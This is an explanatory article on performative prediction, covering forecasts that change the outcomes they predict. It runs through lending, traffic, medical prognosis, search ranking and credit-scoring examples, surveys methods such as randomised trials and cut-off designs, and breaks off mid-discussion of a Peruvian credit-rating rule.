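# Performative prediction: when forecasts influence the outcomes they are scored on

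## How a prediction can change what it predicts

A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that economic forecasts move market prices and election forecasts affect turnout. Similarly, a doctor's estimate of a patient's risk of heart disease changes the treatment and therefore the risk. Economists and sociologists have argued about such effects since the 1920s. Machine learning researchers came to the subject late, with a mathematical framework that Perdomo and colleagues published in 2020.

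A prediction can make the predicted outcome more likely or less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. A video platform makes a self-fulfilling prediction when it predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A navigation service's prediction of light traffic on a route is self-negating if drivers respond by switching to that route and filling it up.

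A prediction here is usually a probability, such as a 20% chance that a borrower will default, and the outcome is what then happens. A loss is a number that measures how wrong the prediction was, so lower is better. Under squared error, a common loss, a 20% forecast has a loss of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 if the borrower defaults and 0.2² = 0.04 if the borrower repays. A set of forecasts is calibrated if events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. This is a weak requirement, since a lender can meet it by giving every applicant the average default rate. Statisticians normally use both loss and calibration on the assumption that the forecast does not affect the outcome.

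### A lender that creates part of its own risk

To drop that assumption, replace the fixed outcome with a response function: a rule R that gives the outcome, or its probability, for each prediction that could be made. (Machine learning uses a richer version, the distribution map, which gives all the data that appear after a model goes into use.)

Suppose a lender prices predicted default into the interest rate. A higher prediction means a higher rate, higher rates mean larger payments, and larger payments push more borrowers into default. Let the response function be

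R(p) = 0.04 + 0.6p.

Suppose a lender charges higher interest rates to borrowers it predicts are more likely to default, and the higher rates make default more likely. Borrowers with a predicted default risk of 0% default 4% of the time, and every ten points of predicted default add six points of actual default. If the lender first predicts 20%, actual default is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 16%. The lender then lowers its forecast to 16%, which lowers interest rates, and default falls to 13.6%. Each correction removes 40% of the remaining error, so the forecasts approach 10%, the solution to p = 0.04 + 0.6p.

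That value is a fixed point, a prediction that is correct once its own effect has been counted, so that R(p) = p. At 10%, the lender's records show no error because the predicted and actual default rates match. But the same borrower would have only a 4% chance of defaulting if the lender predicted they were safe and charged them accordingly, so the higher price accounts for the other six percentage points.

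A forecast can be self-negating. Suppose p is the published probability that a bridge will jam at rush hour, and the resulting probability of a jam is R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. A forecast of 10% draws drivers to the bridge, which then jams on 74% of days. The table shows what happens when both forecasters keep using the last result as their next forecast.

| Round | Default forecast | Actual default | Jam forecast | Actual jams |
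|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 16% | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 16% | 13.6% | 74% | 35.6% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 12.2% | 35.6% | 58.6% |
| 4 | 12.2% | 11.3% | 58.6% | 44.8% |
| Limit | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

The lender approaches the fixed point from one side, while the traffic service overshoots it by less each time. Stronger reactions can prevent this kind of correction from converging. If R(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of 10% produces jams on 90% of days, and a forecast of 90% produces jams on 10%. The service then alternates between these two forecasts forever, although a forecast of 50% would have been right from the start.

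### Morgenstern's pessimism and Merton's prophecy

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, thought that reactions of this kind made economic forecasting impossible. *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman 2014), a history of the first American economic forecasters, quotes his claim from a 1928 book that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure." Morgenstern compared the situation to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty each trying to guess what the other will do, with every guess provoking a counter-guess, and he thought the problem got worse with more than two parties. He also objected that the economy was too complex to show regular patterns.

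The regress does not prove that accurate public forecasts are impossible. The bridge forecast sets off the same kind of chain of reactions and counter-reactions, and that chain settles at 50%. To prove impossibility, Morgenstern also needed the premise that no forecast, whatever its value, could remain accurate once published.

Twenty years later, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948) described the opposite danger, in which a false belief about a situation leads people to act in a way that makes it true. He opened with a parable about a solvent bank and a rumour of insolvency, but his main concern was race in the United States. White trade unionists excluded Black workers, saying that they broke strikes, and the exclusion left many of those workers with few jobs other than strikebreaking. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton pointed out that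 Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where unions had admitted Black workers. Believers in such a prophecy cite the course of events as proof that they were right from the beginning, and Merton called the result a "reign of error". He discussed the self-negating case only in a footnote, where he called it the "suicidal prophecy".

Merton's definition calls the initial belief "false", which assumes there was already a fact for the belief to get wrong. The lending example has no such fact, because the borrower's default rate depends on the interest rate, which depends on the lender's prediction. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, therefore writes "false or arbitrary", where arbitrary means that a different belief would have created a different reality. Under this definition, the test is what would have happened if the belief had been different, and Biggs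 uses it against one of Merton's own examples. Merton held that white Americans withheld schooling from Black Americans because they believed them less intelligent. If the belief was mostly a rationalisation for hatred and fear, changing it alone would not have led white Americans to provide schooling, and the example fails the test.

The definition needs a second change to allow for chance. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, imagines an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Smith's chance of winning exceeds 99.9%. An analyst then predicts on television that Jones will win, and eighteen people who had not meant to vote turn out for Jones, which raises Jones's chance above 99.9%. All ten coins could still fall for Smith, so a definition that requires the forecast to guarantee the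 result would exclude this case. Kopec requires only that publishing the prediction raise the probability of the predicted event. By that standard, a forecast can be self-fulfilling and still be wrong. The lender's forecast of 20% default was too high, but it produced a default rate of 16%, whereas a forecast of zero would have produced 4%.

### When a correct public forecast exists

In 1954 two papers responded to Morgenstern by proving that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome stays within bounds and the response function is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied market prices, and Herbert Simon studied election polls that draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani also distinguished public predictions from private ones, which the forecaster does not reveal and which therefore do not affect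 the outcome.

The general proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that a drawing is enough for a single outcome between 0 and 1. The drawing is a square with the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right. Points on the diagonal are correct forecasts. The graph of R starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Because the graph has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. In symbols, R(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals zero for some p from 0 to 1.

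If the actual chance of a jam doesn't vary continuously with the forecast, a correct forecast is not guaranteed to exist. Suppose the city sends traffic officers to the bridge whenever the published chance of a jam is 50% or more, and the bridge jams on 20% of days with officers and 80% without them. Any forecast below 50% then leads to an 80% chance of a jam, and any forecast of 50% or more leads to a 20% chance. No forecast is correct, because the graph of the actual chance against the forecast jumps across the diagonal at 50%.

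Perdomo proves that a forecaster can get round even this by randomising, if the forecasts are judged by their calibration over many forecasts. On the bridge, the service could toss a coin each day to decide whether to publish 49% or 50%. The first forecast leads to jams 80% of the time and the second 20%, so the bridge jams on about half of all days. The record is therefore calibrated to within a percentage point if the two forecasts are grouped together. Yet on any given day, anyone who knew how the city reacts could have given a far more accurate probability than either number.

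John D. Barrow challenged the continuity assumption in a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, objecting that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things such as choices, and a vote is a discrete choice. His objection holds for a committee of five. But in an electorate of millions whose members switch at different thresholds, the vote share moves in tiny steps, and some forecast will be correct to within one step. The objection holds again when many people act on the same cut-off, as the city does with its officers. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a different limit in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Unless the public forecast draws on a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct one may not exist, even where the economy is otherwise well behaved. Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2026), in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical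 Finance*, stress that the 1954 papers were meant only to show that a correct public forecast was possible. They say that economists then built on the result as though the influence of forecasts could be ignored.

Even where a fixed point exists, the forecaster has to find it. One way is to know R, which includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) observes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If drivers react half as strongly as the traffic service assumes, so that R(p) = 0.8 − 0.3p, its forecast of 50% leads to jams on 65% of days, and the correct forecast is about 62%.

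There may also be more than one fixed point. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do (drivers avoiding a jam) from people who do the same (depositors in a bank run). In the first case the response function slopes downwards and, if continuous, meets the diagonal exactly once. In the second it slopes upwards and can meet the diagonal several times. For example, the S-shaped curve R(p) = 3p² − 2p³ could describe a project's chance of attracting enough backers when the published forecast is p. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% are all correct once published. A forecaster who starts at 40% and keeps correcting the forecast will drift down to 0%, and one who starts at 60% will drift up to 100%, even though the project is the same.

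A correct forecast is not necessarily a good one. The 50% forecast for the project is as accurate as a probability can be, but it leaves the outcome uncertain, while either of the other two forecasts would have settled it. Perdomo constructs cases in which a predictor passes very demanding tests of calibration and still explains none of the variation in outcomes. The difference can affect the people involved more than it affects the score. For example, a lender that correctly forecasts a 10% chance of default has more defaulting customers than one that incorrectly forecasts zero.

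### Three routes from forecast to outcome

A response function gives the outcome for each forecast but doesn't explain how the forecast affects it. Anyone evaluating a predictive system also needs to know the mechanism, because "the outcome" is in practice an entry in a record, and a forecast can affect that entry in three ways.

A prediction can change the event itself, as when a borrower defaults because of a prediction that they would. Shah and Steinhardt's course notes *Predictions Affecting Outcomes* give the example of a child who gets extra training and coaching because adults predict that the child will be good at football.

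The prediction can instead change which events get recorded. When police commanders send extra patrols to a district where software predicts crime, the patrols observe offences that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, so recorded crime rises even if residents behave as before. King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, point out that the same forecast could be self-negating under a different measure. If someone counted crime independently of the patrols, and the patrols deterred offenders, the predicted crime wave would not appear.

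A prediction can also lead someone to alter the record. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well marks an adequate essay generously, and the high mark confirms the expectation. King and Mertens class both this case and the patrols as influence on the measurement rather than on the thing measured. The two deserve separate treatment, because the patrols find offences that did take place, while the generous mark credits the essay with a quality it lacks. The teacher may be unaware of the bias, but betting on forecasts gives people a financial reason to alter the record deliberately. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, a forum post, describes a related case, quoting a journalist's investigation of a poll about the musician Kid Rock. The polling firm had almost no traceable history, and a person in a chat room used by bettors claimed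 to have started it. If the poll was fake, whoever made it tampered with evidence that bettors relied on, but not with the result that settles the bets.

An independent count of offences or a second, blind marker will show whether a prediction influenced what was recorded. Measuring again doesn't reveal a prediction's influence on the borrower, because the borrower really did default.

All three routes differ from a prediction that merely comes true. In Merton's example, astronomers predict the return of Halley's comet, but their prediction doesn't affect its orbit. Other cases are harder to classify. King and Mertens describe a teacher who expects a pupil to excel and would have marked generously if necessary, but the essay is excellent and deserves its high mark. The teacher's expectation made the high mark certain but didn't produce it. They also describe the reverse, in which a teacher's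 confidence leads to harder exercises and so to success, although the pupil would otherwise have found another motive and succeeded anyway. Here the prediction produced the outcome, even though the outcome didn't depend on it. Kopec's test misses this second case because publishing the prediction doesn't change the probability of the outcome. Any comparison of results with and without the prediction would miss it too.

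How well a fulfilled forecast supports the theory behind it also depends on how the forecast influenced the event. Kopec argues that if publishing the forecast makes the event certain, the event would happen whether the theory was true or false, so observing it is no evidence either way. When the influence is weaker, its effect on the evidence is harder to predict. In Kopec's three-voter elections, a candidate's victory favours the analyst's hypothesis by 3 to 1 if the analyst keeps the forecast private. If the voters hear the forecast, the same victory can favour the hypothesis by 2 to 1 or 4 to 1, or count slightly against it, depending on how they react.

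King and Mertens call the mistakes behind self-fulfilling predictions "errors without error signals", and the lender's track record can hide such a mistake completely. A second lender, whose forecasts have no effect on defaults, would have R(p) = 0.10 for every p. Both lenders predict 10%, and both see 10% of borrowers default, so their track records are identical as long as their forecasts don't change. The records differ only when both lenders treat some borrowers as safe, in which case 4% of those borrowers default at the first lender and 10% at the second.

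## Finding out whether a prediction changed the outcome

The two lenders in the previous section had identical track records, although only the first lender's forecasts affected defaults. A model can even look more accurate after its forecasts have done harm. Suppose a hospital treats two groups of 500 patients, and 80% of the first group and 60% of the second survive. A model learns these rates, and doctors stop treating the second group because its forecast is worse. Survival in that group falls to 30%, so 150 more people die.

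The hospital monitors the model with common measures, squared error and the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting as half.

| | All treated | Second group untreated, old forecasts | Second group untreated, refitted forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for second group | 60% | 60% | 30% |
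| Survival in second group | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Squared error | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.185 |
| Deaths | 300 | 450 | 450 |

The AUC rises because the two groups now differ by 50 percentage points instead of 20, which makes survivors easier to pick out. Squared error gets worse at first because a forecast of 60% is now badly wrong. Once the hospital refits the model, the error drops below its original level, because a 30% chance leaves less uncertainty than a 60% chance. The refitted model looks better than the original on both measures.

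A model that helps patients can score worse as a result. Suppose instead that the hospital began by treating nobody, with the same survival rates, and doctors used the forecasts to start treating the second group. If survival there rises from 60% to 78%, the model has saved 90 lives, but its AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.52 because the two groups now survive at nearly the same rate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of hospital readmission. A warning that a patient will probably return leads staff to arrange follow-up care, and if the care works, the warning looks wrong.

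### When a harmful model looks accurate

A model can do harm and keep its AUC under fairly ordinary conditions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) studies two groups of patients under three assumptions: doctors treated everybody or nobody before the model's launch, they treat only the group with the higher forecast after it, and the mix of patients stays the same.

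If the forecast is of survival and the treatment harms neither group, the AUC cannot fall. Only one group's treatment changes, so either the group with the poor forecast loses a helpful treatment or the group with the good forecast gains one, and both changes widen the gap in survival. A rise in AUC therefore means harm if doctors used to treat everybody, and benefit if they used to treat nobody. If the forecast is of something bad, such as a heart attack, and doctors treat the high-risk group, a helpful treatment narrows the gap between the groups and lowers the AUC, whether the change helped or harmed patients.

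Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of a cancer centre that wants to give dying patients less radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival, who tend to have slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would have helped. Those patients then die early, as the model predicted. In simulations, the researchers found harmful cases in which the AUC rose by more than 0.1, even when the treatment did not work much better in one group than in the other.

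Calibration gives a clearer warning, but only until the model is refitted. The same paper proves that if a model is calibrated both on the old data and after launch, using it has not changed outcomes in either group, because doctors treat each group as before or the change in treatment makes no difference. In the hospital example, patients given a 60% chance of survival survive only 30% of the time, so the model is miscalibrated as soon as it is used. Refitting removes this gap, so the hospital has to keep the original forecasts and compare them with outcomes before it refits. Even then, a new drug or a sicker set of patients could explain the gap. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI mostly concerns predictive performance, which would not catch these cases.

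### Coma forecasts and the withdrawal of life support

The calibration check needs data from before anyone acted on the forecast, and some fields have very little. Doctors who expect a comatose patient never to recover often withdraw life support, and the patient then dies. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, argue that this is a problem of knowledge as well as ethics, because the death hides any error in the forecast. Some of these patients would have died anyway, and the hospital's records don't distinguish them from those who would have lived. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls the forecast "operative" for the first group, because it changes only how they die, and "transformative" for the second.

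The records don't show what would have happened if life support had continued, so Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 specialists to review 1,431 deaths at a single centre. Three or four specialists independently estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive with continued life support. In 913 cases (64%) at least one of them put the chance at 1% or more, and in 227 (16%) all of them did. The result depends heavily on the threshold, since only 203 patients (14%) had even one specialist who put the chance at 10% or more.

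These figures can't be read as a count of people who would have lived, because the specialists knew that the patients had died and had trained in a field where withdrawal is common. Also, 564 of the deaths came from organ failure or another cardiac arrest, so only 867 followed withdrawal because of a poor neurological forecast. The study is better evidence of how little we can learn from the outcomes. The share of the centre's patients who could have had a good outcome is 26% if all 1,431 deaths are counted as unavoidable and 86% if none are.

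Following patients whose doctors kept treating them is more informative. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) tracked 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. A single warning sign in the first week was sometimes wrong. Of the 29 patients who were tested and later did well, 5 had no pupil or corneal reflexes. But none of the 16 patients with two or more bad signs at two weeks did well.

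That result supports bleak forecasts for patients with several bad signs, and studies in South Korea and Italy had similar findings. None of the 16 patients recovered, but with so few patients the true recovery rate could still be as high as about 20%. The German study also excluded 39 patients because their doctors had withdrawn support early. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly under continued care, so probably few of them would have recovered, though nobody could observe this.

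A fixed rule can also stop doctors from discovering that a treatment has improved. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model used to rule out ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. If the rule excludes stem-cell transplant recipients, doctors will get no new data on whether better machines could now save them.

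### Withholding the prediction at random

The most reliable test is to withhold the prediction in some randomly chosen cases. The hospital computes a forecast for every patient but shows doctors only some of the forecasts. Among patients with the same forecast, it then compares those whose doctors saw it with those whose doctors didn't. In the example, 60% of patients in the second group survive when their doctors have not seen the forecast and 30% survive when they have, so showing it lowers survival by 30 percentage points.

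van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising clinicians instead of patients, so that some have access to the model and others don't. A doctor who sees forecasts for half of their patients may apply the same reasoning to the other half, and the trial would then underestimate the effect. Both arms must also record outcomes in the same way, since a prediction can influence the record as well as the event.

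The main obstacle is the number of patients a trial needs. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial that randomises individual patients needs about 45 in each arm to have a good chance of detecting a fall in survival from 60% to 30%, and nearly 10,000 in each arm for a fall from 60% to 58%. Randomising whole clinics raises the number further because patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other. If a forecast helps low-risk patients and hurts high-risk ones, the effects can also cancel out in the overall result. A trial can miss such effects unless it compares patients within each range of forecasts.

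Showing or hiding a forecast reveals whether it affects the outcome, but not what effect a different forecast would have had. Finding that out requires varying the forecast itself. Suppose each of the two lenders randomly changes some of its 10% forecasts to 8% and others to 12%, and sets interest rates accordingly. The first lender sees default rates of 8.8% and 11.2%, while the second, whose forecasts have no effect, sees 10% in both groups. About 2,500 loans in each group would usually be enough to tell the lenders apart. The drawback is that some borrowers pay more because of a forecast the lender knows is too high.

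### Randomising the action

An investigator who can't control the prediction may still be able to randomise the action that follows from it. The hospital could randomise treatment within the second group. This measures the effect of treatment, which is the same as the effect of the forecast only if the forecast influences the outcome solely through treatment. If a bleak forecast also discourages the patient's family from seeking other care, the trial won't measure that effect.

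Online search suits this method because the action is visible on the page. A search engine places the results it predicts to be most relevant at the top, and a high position itself attracts clicks. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this effect in *An engine not a camera*. They had no access to Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results on the user's screen. For each new search, the extension took about 40 milliseconds to choose an arrangement at random, such as one with the first two results swapped. Over five months, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, almost all of them on Google.

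Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, a loss of 44% of its clicks. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. On the small share of searches that triggered a box of shopping offers, the box, advertisements and a drop of one place together cut its clicks by 66%.

Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. A search engine that judged its ranking by clicks would therefore have found support for any of the orders tested, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare to an echo chamber. But Google's ranking did contain real information, since its first choice drew more clicks in the top position than other results did when the extension moved them there.

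The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the participants may not be typical users. The design also assumes that an altered search doesn't affect how someone behaves in the next one. That is plausible for occasional swaps, but if Google permanently made its results worse, people might learn to trust the top position less. The European Commission had to stop its experiment on Bing after a week because the changes degraded the results too much.

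### Performative power

The extension gives a lower bound on what Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define as the most a firm can change participants' behaviour through its algorithm. In symbols,

P = max over f of the average over participants u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is how participant u behaves now, z_f(u) is how they would behave if the firm used algorithm f, dist is a chosen measure of the difference, and E is the expected value. If the first lender now predicts 10% and could choose any forecast from 0% to 20%, it could change the default rate by at most six percentage points, so P = 0.06. Since P is a maximum, the measured effect of just one alternative algorithm gives a lower bound on it. For Google's power over clicks on its top result, swapping the first two results gives a lower bound of 19 percentage points.

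A model builder can use P to decide whether steering matters. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm that learns from past data gets within 4LP of the lowest loss it could achieve by accounting for its influence, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. When P is close to zero, the firm has almost nothing to gain from steering.

The measure also has a use in competition law. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival shopping services in search results and displaying its own prominently, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Regulators normally have to define a market before they can measure a firm's power in it, which is difficult for platforms that charge users nothing. To measure performative power, they need only measure how much the algorithm changes behaviour. Hardt and colleagues caution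 that showing a firm has this power does not by itself show harm.

### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

Without an experiment, researchers can get part of the comparison from a cut-off in the decision rule. If doctors treat everyone with a forecast of 70% or more, patients at 69% and 71% are almost alike apart from their treatment, so a jump in survival at 70% is probably due to the treatment. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. It requires stored forecasts and many cases near the cut-off. It fails if people can push a case over the cut-off or if another rule uses the same one. Even when it works, it measures the effect only for cases near the cut-off.

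Hardt and colleagues take their main estimate of performative power from such a study, by Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015), of advertisements on a search engine. The engine scored each advertisement and put the one with the higher score in the first slot, so the researchers could compare advertisements that narrowly won the slot with those that narrowly lost it. Being first brought 0.0048 extra clicks per impression (each time a user sees the advertisement), a 21% gain over the second slot's average of 0.0233.

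That 21% is not directly comparable with the 44% from the browser extension, because the first is a gain over the lower position and the second is a loss from the higher one. When both are measured as losses, losing first place reduces an advertisement's clicks by about 17% and those of Google's top unpaid result by 44%. The two studies also covered different content, and the advertising estimate applies only to near ties.

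Wisconsin's public schools use forecasts that are meant to help prevent the outcome they predict. The state's early warning system estimates each student's chance of graduating and labels some students as at high risk, so that schools can help them. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used nearly ten years of data and compared students on either side of the cut-offs between labels. The system ranked students accurately by their risk of dropping out. Its estimated effect on graduation was a single-digit percentage increase, but the study could not rule out that it had no effect.

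A small jump at the cut-off could mean that schools ignored the labels, had no effective help to offer, or helped students on both sides of the line. In the last case, the system may have done good that this design cannot detect. The study also found that the state could direct help about as efficiently using only information about schools and districts, because dropout risk depends so strongly on where students go to school. So even an accurate forecast of each student's risk may add little to a decision about where to send help.

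### Learning the effect from past records

Many organisations have only old records, and even a large number of these may not be enough to tell whether a forecast changed the outcome. Suppose a lender's forecast depends only on an applicant's debt, x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast is p = 0.2x, and the default rate also turns out to be 0.2x. Perhaps debt causes all of the default and the forecast has no effect. Or perhaps the forecast contributes, and the default rate is 0.08x + 0.6p, which also equals 0.2x. The records fit both explanations because applicants with the same debt always received the same forecast.

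*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) identifies three situations in which past records can separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of the applicant's features. In the first, the forecasts had a random component, so similar applicants sometimes received different ones. In the second, the forecasting model was more complex than the direct relationship between the features and the outcome. If the forecast is a curved function of debt, and the lender knows that the direct effect of debt on default is linear, any matching curve in the default rate must come from the forecast. In the third, the model gave only a few distinct outputs, such as "low" and "high", so the forecast jumps at points where the features change smoothly. The cut-off design uses the same idea.

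When one of these conditions holds, the lender can add the old forecast to the inputs of a new model and estimate how outcomes would change under other forecasts. To do this, it must have saved each forecast alongside the outcome, which many organisations don't do. The last two conditions also rely on assumptions about the shape of the direct relationship, which the lender can't fully check from its records. If debt's direct effect follows a curve, the lender will mistake it for the effect of the forecast.

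Comparing outcomes before and after launch is even weaker. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that other policies may have changed at the same time, or outcomes may already have been getting better or worse. A hospital can still use the comparison to spot a large fall in survival and then investigate it with a better method.

### When a trial group misleads

A careful test on some users can give the wrong answer about what happens when all users receive a forecast. Suppose a navigation service tests its forecasts on 1% of drivers. It predicts that a back road will be clear, a few drivers move there, and the road stays clear. If every driver received the same forecast, so many would take the back road that it would fill up.

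*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically how wrong a model can be about a population when it has trained on a sample that reacted to its predictions. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions and the population negates them, so repeated retraining on the sample makes the model look better while it becomes less useful. The paper assumes this case in order to derive a guarantee, which doesn't imply that trials usually turn out this way.

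The guarantee depends on the number of people in the sample, n, and the number who changed their behaviour because of the predictions, m. It weakens as the share m/n grows, so an organisation that influences more of its sample learns less about everyone else. The paper illustrates this trade-off with German employment records from 1975 to 2017. If a job centre trains people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment, and the training works, more and more of the centre's later data come from people whose prospects it has changed. Using m/n to estimate how many people outside the trial would respond assumes that they react about as often as those inside it.

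For the navigation service, a better trial would randomise whole cities, so that all drivers on the same roads receive the forecasts. The results would then reflect the back road filling up, but a trial in ten cities would have only ten independent cases.

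## Credit scores and crime forecasts

Lenders and police forces often don't learn the outcomes they forecast, whereas a hospital that withholds a forecast from some doctors still learns whether each patient survived. A lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, and police record few drug offences on streets they don't patrol. In both fields, a forecast can change both what happens and which events are recorded.

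### The claim that credit scores create distress

A credit score condenses a person's borrowing history into a number. The best-known score in the United States, FICO, runs from 300 to 850. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) argue that a low score can create the financial distress it is supposed to indicate, because it makes borrowing more expensive. They make the same argument about scores that employers and insurers use. They also describe a slower process in which discrimination leaves people short of money, they pay their bills late, and the late payments count in the score as neutral evidence of unreliability.

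The mechanism is plausible, but Citron and Pasquale offer little evidence of how large its effect is. For the causal step, they cite a law-journal article that describes the same mechanism. They also cite an analysis of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at different credit bureaus, the companies that collect borrowing records. This suggests that some people pay more because of which bureau their lender consulted, but not that paying more made them default.

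Comparing borrowers at high and low interest rates can't show whether higher rates cause defaults, because lenders charge more to people they already expect to default. High rates may also put off careful borrowers and leave a riskier group, which economists call adverse selection. A useful test has to separate the rate's effect on who borrows from its effect on whether they repay.

### Changing the price at random

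*Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009) separated the effect of the interest rate from the effect of selection in an experiment with a South African lender that typically charged about 200% a year. The lender mailed offers to 57,533 former clients at randomly chosen interest rates, and 4,348 of them took out a loan. After these clients had accepted the advertised rate, the lender surprised some of them with a lower one. The study measured the effect of the interest rate by comparing clients who accepted the same offer but then paid different rates, and the effect of selection by comparing clients who accepted different offers but then paid the same rate.

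Neither effect was clear. A cut of one percentage point in the monthly rate reduced the share of months in arrears by about 3%, but this estimate was only marginally significant. Clients who had accepted higher offers defaulted slightly more, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

A third random change had a larger effect. The lender promised some clients that they would keep their low rate on future loans for a year if they repaid on time, and this reduced their default by 13% to 21%, depending on the measure. Expected future rates may therefore affect default more than current rates do. Borrowers have more reason to repay when doing so can raise a low score.

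A larger experiment in Mexico measured the effect of interest rates on default more precisely. Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (*Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards*, 2025) studied 144,000 people who already held a bank's credit card, so the new terms could not affect who applied. The bank randomly assigned them annual rates of 15%, 25%, 35% or 45% for 26 months. Cutting the rate from 45% to 15% lowered default by 2.5 percentage points, from a base of 19%. Regulators at Mexico's central bank had predicted a fall of 8.6 points.

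These results give a rough slope for the response function of the lender in the first section. If the lender adds one point of annual interest for each point of predicted default, and the effect found in Mexico is the same at every rate, each extra point of predicted default causes about 0.08 points of actual default, compared with 0.6 in the invented example. If 19% of borrowers default, the lender's pricing accounts for about 1.6 of those 19 points. A slope of 0.6 would require the lender to add about seven points of interest for each point of predicted default.

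The rate cut had no effect on the newest customers, who had held the card for less than a year and defaulted at twice the rate of those who had held it for at least two years. Using employment records and mass layoffs, Castellanos and colleagues estimated that losing a job raised default by 7.6 points over 18 months, about seven times the effect of the 30-point rate change over the same period. The difference seems to come from the amounts of money involved, since each 1,000 pesos of lost cash raised default by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points, whether the cause was unemployment, higher interest or a higher minimum payment.

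The price of credit can matter more to people who already owe a lot. Dobbie and Song (2019), in *Targeted Debt Relief and the Origins of Financial Distress*, studied 78,438 Americans who had asked a credit counselling agency for help with credit card debt. The agency randomly offered some of them better repayment terms, with lower monthly payments and less total interest. Among those with the most debt, the largest interest reduction cut bankruptcy filings by 3.5 percentage points, or a third, and raised employment by 4.2 percentage points.

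Lower monthly payments didn't help, and may have increased bankruptcies. They lengthened repayment by four months on average, which gave borrowers more time to lose a job or have some other setback. But the experiment randomised the whole package, so to separate the effects of its parts, Dobbie and Song compared people who held the same cards but owed different shares of their debt on each. They had to assume that those shares were unrelated to how much the relief would help.

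Studies disagree on whether larger loans make default more likely. Adams, Einav and Levin (2007), in *Liquidity Constraints and Imperfect Information in Subprime Lending*, found that default on car loans rose significantly with loan size. They also found that the riskiest borrowers wanted the largest loans, though pricing by risk greatly reduced this problem. Dobbie and Skiba, in *Information Asymmetries in Consumer Lending*, studied payday loans, which are small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. They found that lending the same person $100 more made default 3.7% to 4.6% less likely. But people who chose loans $100 larger were 7.0% to 8.4% more likely to default than similar people who chose smaller ones. A payday lender that looked only at its records would therefore conclude that larger loans cause default, even though they slightly reduced it.

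### Changing the credit record

A bad credit score can stop someone from borrowing at all, as well as raise the cost of a loan. A banking rule in Peru made it possible to measure the effect on access to credit. Banks there rate each borrower's risk, and if they disagree, all of them must adopt the worst rating given by any bank that holds at least 20% of the borrower's debt. Suppose someone owes 19% of their debt in dollars to a bank that rates them badly, and the rest in Peruvian soles to a bank that rates them well. If the dollar rises enough to bring the first bank's share to 20%, the second bank must downgrade the borrower, even though the borrower has done nothing different.

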